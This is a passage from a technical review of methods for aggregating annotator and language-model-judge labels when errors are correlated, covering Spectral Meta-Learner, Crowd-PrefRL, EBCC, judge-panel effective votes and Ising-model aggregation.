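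The diagonal of the observed matrix doesn't follow this pattern because an annotator always agrees with themselves, so Parisi and colleagues estimate it from the other entries. The logarithm of each of these covariances should be the sum of two numbers, one for each annotator, and they find the numbers that best fit all the equations. Fifteen annotators give 105 equations for 15 unknowns, so noise in one pair's covariance has little effect on the estimates.

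The eigenvector gives only relative reliability unless b is known. If 90% of items were harmless, 1 − b² would be 0.36. A researcher who assumed balanced labels would then estimate an annotator's balanced accuracy at 68% when it was really 80%, but would still rank the annotators correctly.

Parisi and colleagues estimate the labels themselves by a weighted vote, with the eigenvector entries as weights, and call this method the Spectral Meta-Learner (SML). Its weights approximate the maximum-likelihood weights most closely when annotators are only slightly better than chance. SML gives very good annotators too little weight. For three annotators with accuracies of 70%, 70% and 90%, the weights are proportional to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, so the vote is tied when the best annotator disagrees with the other two, whereas maximum likelihood would choose the best annotator's label.

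In a simulation with 100 independent annotators, 600 items and balanced accuracies between 30% and 80%, the annotator with the largest eigenvector entry was the most accurate at least 80% of the time. SML was also significantly more accurate than majority vote. A second test of SML used 17 real datasets, with 33 machine-learning programs as the annotators. EM started from SML did as well as or better than EM started from majority vote on every dataset, including those where many programs made identical errors.

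### Preferences from a simulated crowd

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies SML to training an agent from comparisons. The system selects pairs of short clips of the agent's behavior on which several reward models disagree, and every annotator chooses the better clip in every pair. SML turns these choices into one label per pair. Training then continues as in ordinary RLHF, and the cycle repeats with new clips.

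All the annotators were simulated. Each chose according to a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a randomly drawn β between 0.1 and 10. Some put more weight on the end of a clip than on its beginning, and each had up to a 20% chance of making an accidental mistake. The resulting error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12–37% that an earlier study observed in people.

Chhan and colleagues drew 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 annotators and compared SML with majority vote on labels for a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. SML's error rate was lower in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. The advantage grew with the spread of error rates within the crowd, as expected, since majority vote's equal weights are close to ideal when everyone is equally reliable. SML also beat the best individual annotator in nearly all crowds.

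These annotators did not satisfy the independence assumption exactly, because under the Bradley–Terry model they are all more likely to err on the same near-ties. SML still worked. But the simulation did not include a shared misunderstanding, so it provides little evidence about how SML performs when annotators have all read the same misleading instructions.

The researchers then tested whether better labels produce better behaviour. They picked one crowd of 15 in which SML's error rate was about four percentage points lower than majority vote's, and another in which the two error rates were similar. They trained agents on three tasks: the walking robot, a walking four-legged robot and a running "cheetah". With the first crowd, SML led to higher returns than majority vote on all three tasks, and its returns on the two walking tasks were close to those from error-free labels. With the second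 crowd, the benefits were minimal.

Chhan and colleagues suggest that small gains in label quality compound, because a better reward model early in training leads to better behaviour to compare later. That is plausible, but the first crowd was close to a best case for SML. They also dropped the best two and worst two of ten runs before computing averages and error bars, so the error bars understate how much results vary between runs. The only other aggregation method they tried was majority vote, so their results don't show whether SML is better than Dawid–Skene for this purpose.

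### A minority with different values

A serious objection to estimating reliability from agreement is that an annotator who judges by a different standard disagrees with the majority in much the same way as one who judges badly. In SML, minority annotators whose goals are unrelated to the majority's get weights near zero, as do people who click at random. If their goals conflict with the majority's, their weights are negative, and the method counts each of their votes as evidence for the opposite choice.

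Parisi and colleagues studied a hostile version of this problem, in which a "cartel" of annotators tries to steer the result towards its own target. Members of a cartel agree with one another more than their accuracy would predict, so the covariance matrix has rank two instead of one. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, one eigenvector corresponds to the honest annotators and the other to the cartel. SML uses the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue and, with enough data, gives the other group no weight.

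Which one is larger depends on the sum of a_i² within each group, where a_i measures how accurately a member follows the group's own target. A small group can therefore dominate the estimate if its members are consistent enough. Suppose 11 annotators follow the intended reward with 70% accuracy and four follow an unrelated goal with 90% accuracy. The sums are 11 × 0.16 = 1.76 and 4 × 0.64 = 2.56, so SML's labels would follow those of the four. These would match the intended reward only half the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority vote.

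*Crowd-PrefRL* redefines a cartel as any minority whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's, and answers the objection by looking for such groups. The method was tested on a simulated hopping robot with 15 simulated annotators, 11 of whom wanted the robot to move forward quickly while four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, after 25,000 steps, the two goals conflicted slightly in the robot's behaviour. The minority's weights were below a threshold of about zero, and the majority's were above it.

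Among 150 annotators, split 110 to 40, a standard clustering method found the two groups without being given the number of groups in advance. Chhan and colleagues then ran SML separately on each group. Judged by each group's own standard, the resulting labels had no errors for the majority and an error rate of about 1% for the minority, so a developer could train a separate reward model for each group.

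After 100,000 steps, the robot had learned both to move fast and to jump high. Clips with faster movement also had higher jumps, so both groups preferred the same clips and the clusters disappeared. A single cluster therefore means that annotators agree about the behaviour they have seen. They may still want different things and disagree again once the agent's behaviour changes.

Clustering also cannot distinguish different values from a shared mistake. Four annotators who misread the instructions and thought they should reward jumping would give the same labels as four who actually prefer it. The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) has a similar limit with hostile annotators. It uses agreement rates to split a crowd into two groups, but it needs either one trusted annotator or the assumption that most annotators are honest to identify the honest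 group.

This only partly answers the objection. Agreement can show a developer that a group exists, but someone still has to find out why the group disagrees with other annotators, for example by asking its members. If the reason is a difference in values, someone also has to decide what to do about it. Crowd-PrefRL mentions balancing the goals, training personalised agents or letting people set the weights, but leaves the choice to future work.

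### What the labels have to provide

Estimating reliability from agreement requires that several annotators label each item, that most of them do better than chance, and that their errors are independent. This can take many more labels than labeling each item once. *Crowd-PrefRL* needs every annotator to label every pair of clips, so a crowd of 15 must provide 15 labels per comparison. The experiments did not test whether 15 times as many comparisons with one label each would have trained a better agent.

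Dawid–Skene can work with less overlap than covariance estimation because it compares each annotator with the inferred labels instead of with every other annotator. If three of 15 annotators are randomly assigned to each item, any given pair shares only about 29 items out of 1,000, and its average product has a standard error of about 0.18, which is as large as the products in the three-annotator example. With no overlap, as in the PRISM dataset, agreement can't be used to estimate reliability, although methods that learn a shared reward can work with one label per item.

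Independence can be partly tested when there are at least four annotators. The rank-one pattern then requires E_12 E_34, E_13 E_24 and E_14 E_23 to be equal, and they usually won't be if one pair shares mistakes. But the test misses dependence that affects every pair equally. In the example with easy and hard items, every pair of annotators has an average product of 0.52, which fits the pattern exactly but gives the wrong accuracy.

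## Crowd-worker models that allow annotators to share mistakes

When one annotator with 70% accuracy copies another, the three-annotator formula estimates that both are 100% accurate and that an independent annotator with 80% accuracy is only 62% accurate. The first two never disagree, so the average product of their labels is 1, while the average product of each one's labels with the third annotator's is 0.24. The formula therefore gives 1 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 1 for each of the first two and 0.24 × 0.24 / 1 = 0.0576 for the third.

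A vote weighted by these estimates always follows the copiers and is right 70% of the time, while the third annotator alone is right 80% of the time. Collecting more items doesn't help, since the agreement rates in the example are already exact. Checking how well the model fits doesn't reveal the problem either, because a Dawid–Skene model with two perfect annotators and one 62% accurate annotator reproduces the frequency of every pattern of answers.

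The four-annotator check from the previous section detects the problem. With a fourth annotator who is also independent and 80% accurate, E_12 E_34 is 1 × 0.36 = 0.36, but E_13 E_24 is 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.058.

### A hidden source for each group

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, turn this check into a method for yes-or-no questions. They add a layer to the Dawid–Skene model, so that each group of annotators has a hidden source between the truth and their answers. Members of a group respond only to their source, and the sources are independent of one another given the truth. For true label y, the probability of a set of answers is

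P(answers | y) = ∏_g Σ_s P(s | y) ∏_i P(y_i | s),

where s is the answer of group g's source and the last product covers the annotators in that group. If every group has one member, this is equivalent to the Dawid–Skene model.

Suppose yes and no are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions. If a source is right 75% of the time and an annotator reproduces its answer 90% of the time, the annotator's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. Two such annotators from different groups have a covariance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, as before. Two from the same group share a source, so their covariance depends on how often they match the source rather than the truth, and it rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The covariance matrix therefore follows one rank-one pattern for pairs in the same group and another for all other pairs.

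To find the groups, Jaffe and colleagues take four annotators at a time and compute r_ij r_kl − r_il r_kj, where r_ij is the covariance between annotators i and j. If all four come from different groups, this is 0.16 × 0.16 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0. If only i and j share a group, it is 0.64 × 0.16 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.077. The score for a pair (i, j) is the sum of the absolute values over all choices of k and l, and a high score suggests that the pair shares mistakes. A clustering algorithm then uses these scores to group the annotators. The number of groups is unknown, so the method tries each possibility and keeps the one that fits the covariances best.

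Once the groups are known, the researchers can use any method that assumes independence, because the assumption holds at each level. They use the Spectral Meta-Learner (SML) from the previous section, first within each group to infer the source's answers and then across sources to infer the truth.

This limits the weight of a group's agreement. If nine annotators who share the 75% source all say yes, the odds in favour of yes are at most 3 to 1, compared with about 2,050 to 1 if they were independent. Three independent annotators with 70% accuracy who all say no would outweigh the nine, because their answers give odds of 12.7 to 1 in favour of no.

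In a simulation with 20 annotators and 10,000 items, one group of annotators shared a source and the rest were independent. When the group had up to six members, the method did about as well as one given the true model. With larger groups, both its grouping of annotators and its labels were less accurate.

Jaffe and colleagues also tested it on programs that look for cancer mutations in DNA. On three datasets, its balanced error rates were 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%. A method that was given every program's exact accuracy but assumed independence got 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3%, so the improvement over that method must come from modelling dependence rather than from better accuracy estimates. But on the second dataset, the best single program had an error rate of 1.8%, lower than any of the combinations.

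The groups also helped the researchers choose which programs to use. When they could use only five, a simple majority vote of the five best programs from different groups had error rates of 2.0%, 2.8% and 2.5%. Choosing the five with the highest estimated accuracy, regardless of group, gave error rates of 2.3%, 4.1% and 2.9%.

None of these annotators were people. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an extension to more than two possible answers, but their demonstration, with 80 annotators in four groups, also uses synthetic data. Covariances between programs are easy to estimate because programs can label every item. They are harder to estimate for crowd workers, who usually label a small part of the dataset, because many pairs of workers have few or no items in common.

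### Hidden types of item

Another approach is to look for groups of items instead of groups of annotators. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, introduce Enhanced Bayesian Classifier Combination (EBCC), which divides each true class into hidden subtypes. Every annotator has a separate error pattern for each subtype, and errors are independent within a subtype. If π_k(g) is the share of class k that belongs to subtype g, then

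P(y_1, …, y_M | y = k) = Σ_g π_k(g) ∏_m A_m(y_m | k, g).

*Leveraging Instance Features for Label Aggregation in Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) explains this as a tensor decomposition. The full table of probabilities for every combination of answers becomes a weighted sum of simpler tables, and the answers are independent within each simpler table. With one subtype per class, the model is independent BCC, an ordinary Bayesian version of Dawid–Skene.

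For example, suppose some annotators like long answers. In 80% of comparisons the better answer is also the longer one, and these annotators choose it 90% of the time. In the other 20% the better answer is shorter, and they choose it only 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 80%, but any two of them are both wrong on 8% of comparisons, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Other annotators ignore length and are 80% accurate on both subtypes.

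Now suppose three annotators who like length choose output A and two who ignore it choose output B. All five are 80% accurate, so Dawid–Skene weights them equally and gives odds of 4 to 1 for A. The subtype model gives odds of about 1.2 to 1 for B, without using the outputs' lengths. This split is more typical of comparisons in which the better output is the shorter one, and in those comparisons the votes of the three annotators who like length are poor evidence.

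EBCC has to infer the labels, subtypes and error rates together. Calculating their exact joint distribution would be impractical, so Li and colleagues use mean-field variational inference, which approximates it by a product of simpler distributions and updates them one at a time. This resembles EM, except that it keeps a distribution for each error rate instead of a single estimate. If an annotator hasn't labelled an item, the model leaves out that annotator's factor. According to the paper, earlier models of correlated workers had trouble with missing labels and large crowds. Some of those models have a term for every pair of annotators, an approach that researchers have since applied to language-model judges.

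On 17 real datasets, EBCC had higher mean accuracy than all 10 benchmark methods. A later comparison by another team, *Towards Long-Term Annotators* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), found only a small advantage over Dawid–Skene. When the methods used a quarter of each dataset at a time, mean accuracy across 22 public datasets was 81.9% for EBCC, 81.4% for Dawid–Skene and 79.6% for majority vote. With all the annotators' labels, EBCC and Dawid–Skene were almost tied, at 82.93% and 82.88%. In both settings, Dawid–Skene had the higher F1 score, which gives more weight to rare classes.

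Most of the gain over majority vote therefore came from weighting annotators by their reliability, which Dawid–Skene already does. EBCC was also slower, for example taking 29 seconds instead of 0.9 on a dataset of relevance judgments. These results don't rule out large benefits where shared mistakes are common, because Liu and colleagues did not measure how strongly the annotators' errors were correlated.

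### Similar annotators and shared mistakes

Some models of "correlated" workers represent similarities between workers, not shared mistakes. For example, *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2014) assumes that workers belong to a few communities, such as careful workers, spammers and people who always give middling ratings. Each worker's confusion matrix is a slightly altered version of their community's.

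Grouping workers into communities helps when individual workers provide few labels. If someone's first five ratings look like those of the middling raters, the model can fill in the rest of their confusion matrix from what it has learned about that community. On four real crowdsourcing datasets, the method was on average 8% more accurate than existing methods with the same number of labels. *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a similar model, which becomes independent BCC when every worker has their own cluster.

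These models correlate workers' error rates, but they still treat workers' answers as independent once the truth and the confusion matrices are known. Two annotators who are each 70% accurate and err independently belong in the same community, but both are wrong on only 9% of items. If one copies the other, both are wrong on 30%. Annotators with different accuracies can also share mistakes. If a 60% accurate annotator makes every mistake that an 80% accurate annotator makes, plus others, both are wrong on 20% of items instead of the 8% expected under independence.

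Annotators violate conditional independence if they tend to make the same mistakes on the same items, but not if they only have similar error rates. A community model gives two copiers similar confusion matrices but still counts their votes as separate evidence, as Dawid–Skene does. Similar accuracy is therefore no reason to discount two annotators' agreement.

### When most annotators share a mistake

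Group and subtype models can find patterns in the answers, but the answers alone may not show which pattern reflects the correct answers. For example, all the annotators might have read the same flawed instructions, which lead to the answer the developer wanted 75% of the time, and each annotator might follow them 90% of the time. Every pair would then have a covariance of 0.64, exactly as if the annotators were independent and 90% accurate. Dawid–Skene would report 90% accuracy when the real figure is 70%. Jaffe and colleagues note the same ambiguity in their model, where a set of independent annotators also fits as a single group whose source is always right.

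The ambiguity can remain even when the annotators fall into clear groups. Suppose three independent annotators with 80% accuracy join the two 70% copiers. The same answers could arise if the copiers were always right and the other three were 62% accurate because they shared a source that was right only 70% of the time. Both explanations give every combination of answers the same probability, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them, but they imply different correct labels for 30% of items.

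EBCC has this problem too. Moving a subtype from one class to another, along with its share of items and its response probabilities, leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Something other than the data, such as a prior belief that annotators are usually right, has to connect subtypes to classes. In the example about length, this belief would favour the correct explanation if three annotators liked long answers and two ignored length. If ten liked long answers instead of three, most annotators would be wrong on the comparisons where the better answer is shorter, and the same belief would favour putting those comparisons in the wrong class.

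### What breaks the tie

A few gold answers can be enough to expose shared mistakes. In the example with two copiers and three independent annotators, the alternative explanation requires the copiers to be perfect, so a single gold answer that differs from theirs rules it out. A developer who checks five random items has an 83% chance of finding one. Checking an item on which the copiers disagree with all three of the others is more efficient, because the copiers are wrong on 96% of these items, which make up about 16% of the total. Ten random gold answers would also probably expose the flawed instructions, since labels that are only 75% correct have a 6% chance of matching all ten. This assumes that whoever writes the gold answers hasn't made the same mistake.

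How a method uses the known answers also matters. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to combine votes, using the known answers to three-quarters of the items, and it reached a mean accuracy of 85.4% on the rest. When they used those answers only to set the starting point for Dawid–Skene, its accuracy was 80.5%, lower than without them. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents a network that is also trained on items with known answers and learns correlations between workers and between items. Of the 12 earlier methods in the paper's comparison, only EBCC modelled correlation between workers.

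Another solution is to start with annotators known to be independent. If a developer knows that one copier and two of the others work separately, the three-annotator formula gives the correct accuracy for all three. The developer can then infer labels from those three and use the labels to assess everyone else. For human annotators, the evidence of independence might be separate training, different instructions or different employers. The evidence has to rule out every possible cause of shared mistakes, which is difficult if the annotators all use the same guidelines.

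*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) shows that detecting copying from shared wrong answers, as some methods for comparing websites do, becomes circular when the dependent group is a majority, because the group's own answers determine which answers look wrong. Its method, designed for AI agents, relies on either the agents' origins or how often their raw answers coincide. Records of origin are evidence from outside the answers, but using raw agreement requires assuming that unusually high agreement means dependence, when two excellent annotators would also agree unusually often.

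Developers can instead assume a particular structure, for example that groups are small and most annotators are independent. This assumption leads to the correct explanation in the case of the two copiers, but it would be wrong in the case of the flawed instructions. Assuming only that each annotator is right more often than wrong isn't enough to decide between the two explanations of the copiers' answers, because it is true under both.

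*Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by treating the experts' majority verdict as the correct answer and predicting it without asking every expert. The model assumes that, for each item, every expert has a hidden score for each possible answer. A multivariate normal distribution describes how these scores vary together and how they relate to an AI classifier's predictions. The system uses the votes it already has to choose the expert whose answer would most reduce its uncertainty, and stops when the chance of mispredicting the verdict is low enough.

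On two medical tasks and two sets of everyday images, this method predicted every verdict correctly with fewer questions on average than the two alternatives tested. Correlation is useful because one expert's vote helps to predict another's. But if five radiologists all miss the same kind of tumour, the method will learn to predict that they miss it. The study therefore shows that modelling correlations between human experts can reduce the number of labels needed, but it does not establish whether doing so makes the labels more accurate. Other recent work on crowds, including *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), still starts by assuming conditional independence.

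### The cost of extra parameters

Modelling shared mistakes requires more parameters, and there are often too few labels to estimate even the simpler model. With five possible answers, each annotator's confusion matrix has 20 free entries, or 60 if each class has three subtypes. With five experts, one classifier and ten possible answers, the model by Kelly and colleagues has 1,431 correlations, although its priors keep poorly supported ones from becoming extreme.

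One of the 22 datasets that Liu and colleagues used has 461 annotators, who gave 1,720 labels to 300 items with five possible answers. They tested the models on a quarter of the items at a time, which left only about one label per annotator. Dawid–Skene's accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 88.0% for majority vote and 87.3% for EBCC. EBCC probably did better than Dawid–Skene because it has priors, which limit how much one label can change its estimate of an annotator. Its handling of shared mistakes is unlikely to explain the difference, because even in the full dataset two randomly chosen annotators have on average only about 0.05 items in common. Independent BCC, which has priors but no subtypes, would have been a better comparison, but Liu and colleagues did not include it.

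Even when every annotator labels every item, modelling shared mistakes does not guarantee better accuracy. On a dataset of 108 bird images, all labelled by the same 39 annotators, Dawid–Skene was 87.0% accurate and EBCC, which allows for shared mistakes, was 82.4% accurate. Each test used only 27 images, which is very little data for learning who errs on which kind of image. A developer who suspects shared mistakes may therefore learn more by having the same annotators label a larger common set of items, some with gold answers, than by fitting a more complex model to scattered labels.

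## How far nine language-model judges repeat each other's errors

Language models now make many judgments that people once made. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes them grading benchmarks, filtering training data and supplying reward signals. Because models can label every item cheaply, a researcher with an answer key can see exactly where the models' mistakes overlap.

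### From a correlation of 0.391 to 2.18 votes

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

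For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors, scoring each item 1 if the judge was wrong and 0 if it was right. On MNLI, the 36 correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391. The effective-votes formula then gives

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

With a method that allows the correlation to differ between pairs of judges, the estimate for all nine was 2.16 effective votes. Groups of five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average. At this correlation, the upper limit is about 2.6, however many judges are added.

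The overlap is also visible in the raw counts. If judges with these error rates erred independently, all nine would be right on about 29 of the 1,000 items and all nine would be wrong on fewer than one. In fact, all nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51.

### What the overlap costs

To express the loss as accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that had the same confusion matrices as the real ones but voted independently. The study also included 1,000 items from RewardBench, a preference task in which the judge picks the better of two responses and the correct answer is known.

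| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the noise. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have made the MNLI panel more accurate. But a developer needs an answer key to know which judge is best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of MNLI items, so the panel was still 4.5 points better, on average, than a judge picked at random.

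Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the other items. But a developer who kept only the unanimous labels as training data would discard two-thirds of the items, and about one in eleven of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

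### Prompts, written reasoning and model families

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' answers more random all left the MNLI panel with between 2.15 and 2.17 effective votes. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning before answering raised the mean correlation to 0.456 and lowered effective votes to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that the models reason in similar ways and so reach the same wrong conclusions, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

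Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The two pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average seven-judge panel.

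Even when a more varied pair does have less correlated errors, the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues use a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are their rates of accepting false claims and ρ is the correlation between those errors:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each accept 25% of false claims, replacing one to lower ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 13.0% to 11.1%, provided the replacement also accepts 25%. If the replacement accepts 30%, the share falls only to 12.7%.

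Gorbett and colleagues found this pattern in 15 models, using classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### Hard items or shared mistakes

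Differences in item difficulty can also make errors correlate, so Kohli sorted the items into three bands by how much the human annotators disagreed and gave each simulated judge a separate confusion matrix for each band. The 94% prediction for MNLI includes this adjustment. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the accuracy gap to difficulty measured this way.

A second check shuffled each judge's errors among items in the same difficulty band. This preserved each judge's error rate in each band but broke any link between judges on particular items. The mean correlation after shuffling was 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came close to 0.391.

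These checks probably underestimate the role of difficulty. Items within a band still differ in difficulty, and using ten bands instead of three doubled the explained share of the MNLI gap to 13.5%. Across the three datasets, 66% to 87% of the gap remained unexplained. Human disagreement is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a language model. If an item is easy for people but confusing for every model, the analysis counts the resulting errors as unexplained dependence.

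Some of the "errors" are also debatable. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. The judges may share a defensible minority reading of these sentences. But this can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench.

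The right fix depends on why the judges make the same errors. If the models share a misconception, adding a judge without it would help. If the items are hard for everyone, adding different judges may not help much, and the developer needs better judges or more information about each item.

### The comparison with people

Kohli estimates that panels of people would provide 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the language models. Kohli takes this as a sign that the problem is specific to language models. The evidence for that is weak, because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the pooled human labels, without tracking who gave which label.

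Draws like these are independent within each item by construction, so they don't preserve any dependence between particular people. The draws' errors correlate across the dataset only because people disagree more on some items than on others.

Suppose 100 annotators work in five teams of 20. On each item, one random team misunderstands the question and all its members answer wrongly, while everyone else is right. Every item has 80 correct labels and 20 wrong ones. Ten labels drawn from the pool have uncorrelated errors, so they count as ten effective votes. But a developer who hired ten people from the same team would get only one effective vote, because they would always be right or wrong together.

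The answer key also favours people, because the correct answer is whatever most of the 100 annotators chose. A mistake that most of them share counts as correct, whoever makes it, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. Kohli's figures therefore cannot show that real human annotators err independently.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that the average rating from a group of human participants tracked the population's average much more closely as the group grew, while averaging several model judges brought only modest gains. The researchers hypothesize that models may be less independent than people. But larger groups of people would naturally get closer to the target, because it was the average human opinion.

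### A panel that beat every judge

A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than its best single judge. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had language models check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". They used seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 3 27B, with three prompts each, making 21 judge configurations. The mean error correlation was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The panel was 95.2% accurate, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

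Varying the model was more useful than varying the prompt. Errors correlated at 0.53 between configurations of the same model and at 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each were 91.8% accurate on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

The answer key was biased towards the panel, however. Scarinci and colleagues had generated a label for each of the 12,726 products, and they accepted it without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it, as happened for 89% of products. An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. From this, they estimate that about 2.1% of the final labels are wrong.

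In almost all of these cases the panel was wrong but got credit, so its true accuracy is probably closer to 93%. The best single judge would lose credit where it made the same mistake and gain credit where it was right. It would have to be right on at least about half of these items to match the panel. The panel's advantage may therefore be real, but it is probably smaller than three points if the best judge often avoided the panel's mistakes.

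It seems to be uncommon for a majority vote to beat the group's strongest model. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested groups of three models on three benchmarks, and the vote beat the strongest model in 10%, 5% and 0.6% of groups, respectively.

Panels with similar effective votes can perform so differently because the average correlation between pairs does not determine how often the majority is wrong. For example, three judges might each err on half of all yes-or-no items, with no correlation between any two judges' errors, which gives the panel three effective votes. If all three are wrong on a quarter of the items and exactly one is wrong on each of the rest, the majority is wrong 25% of the time. If all three are right on a quarter of the items and exactly two are wrong on each of the rest, the majority is wrong 75% of the time.

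In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves the related result that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model fails at once. In a test of 67 models on mathematics problems, all of them failed on the same 5.2% of problems, over twice the 2.3% predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations.

### The same wrong answers across hundreds of models

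When a question has more than two possible answers, researchers can also check whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong answer. Choosing the same wrong answer is better evidence of a shared misconception than a correlation between errors, because difficulty alone could make both models fail without leading them to the same answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. The models matched 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random choices among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common might match more often than chance.

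Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Shared errors also distort a judge's estimate of how accurate other models are. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. In RLHF, this kind of judge would reward a system for repeating the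 judge's mistakes.

The available measurements give no evidence that newer models' errors are more independent than those of Kohli's nine judges. Li and colleagues tested a panel of 32 judges on the same three datasets, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. By Kohli's measure, this panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, fewer than Kohli's panel had on each. These figures imply mean correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's panel. The comparison does not isolate the effect of newer models, because the larger panel also contained older models and up to five from the same company.

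The 32-judge panel beat its best member only on SNLI, by 86.5% to 85.3%. Li and colleagues also tried smaller panels, starting with the five or seven most accurate judges. They could always raise the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, by replacing one or two members with less accurate judges whose errors overlapped less. They chose and evaluated these panels on the same items, so the gains on new items may be smaller.

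## Ising models that correct for correlated judges

A developer who can't find more independent judges can still change how they combine the judges' votes. Jaffe and colleagues combined votes from dependent annotators by assigning each annotator to a single group. This works poorly for language models, since a model may share training data with one judge and an architecture with another. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) therefore models the dependence between each pair of judges separately. It uses the Ising model from physics, which describes magnets whose neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way.

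### Tendencies and couplings

Suppose K judges each vote yes (1) or no (0) on an item whose true label y is also 1 or 0. If J_j is judge j's vote, the probability of a set of votes is

P(J₁, …, J_K | y) = exp( Σ_j h_j(y) J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk(y) J_j J_k ) / Z(y).

Here h_j(y) is judge j's tendency to vote yes when the label is y, and W_jk(y) is the coupling between judges j and k. Z(y) makes the probabilities of all vote patterns add up to 1. With the other votes held fixed, a yes from judge k multiplies the odds of a yes from judge j by e^W. A coupling of 0.69 doubles the odds, and a negative coupling lowers them. If every coupling is zero, the model is the Dawid–Skene model for two possible answers.

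Let π be the share of items whose label is yes. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of a yes label:

log(π/(1 − π)) + log(Z(0)/Z(1)) + Σ_j [h_j(1) − h_j(0)] J_j + Σ_{j<k} [W_jk(1) − W_jk(0)] J_j J_k.

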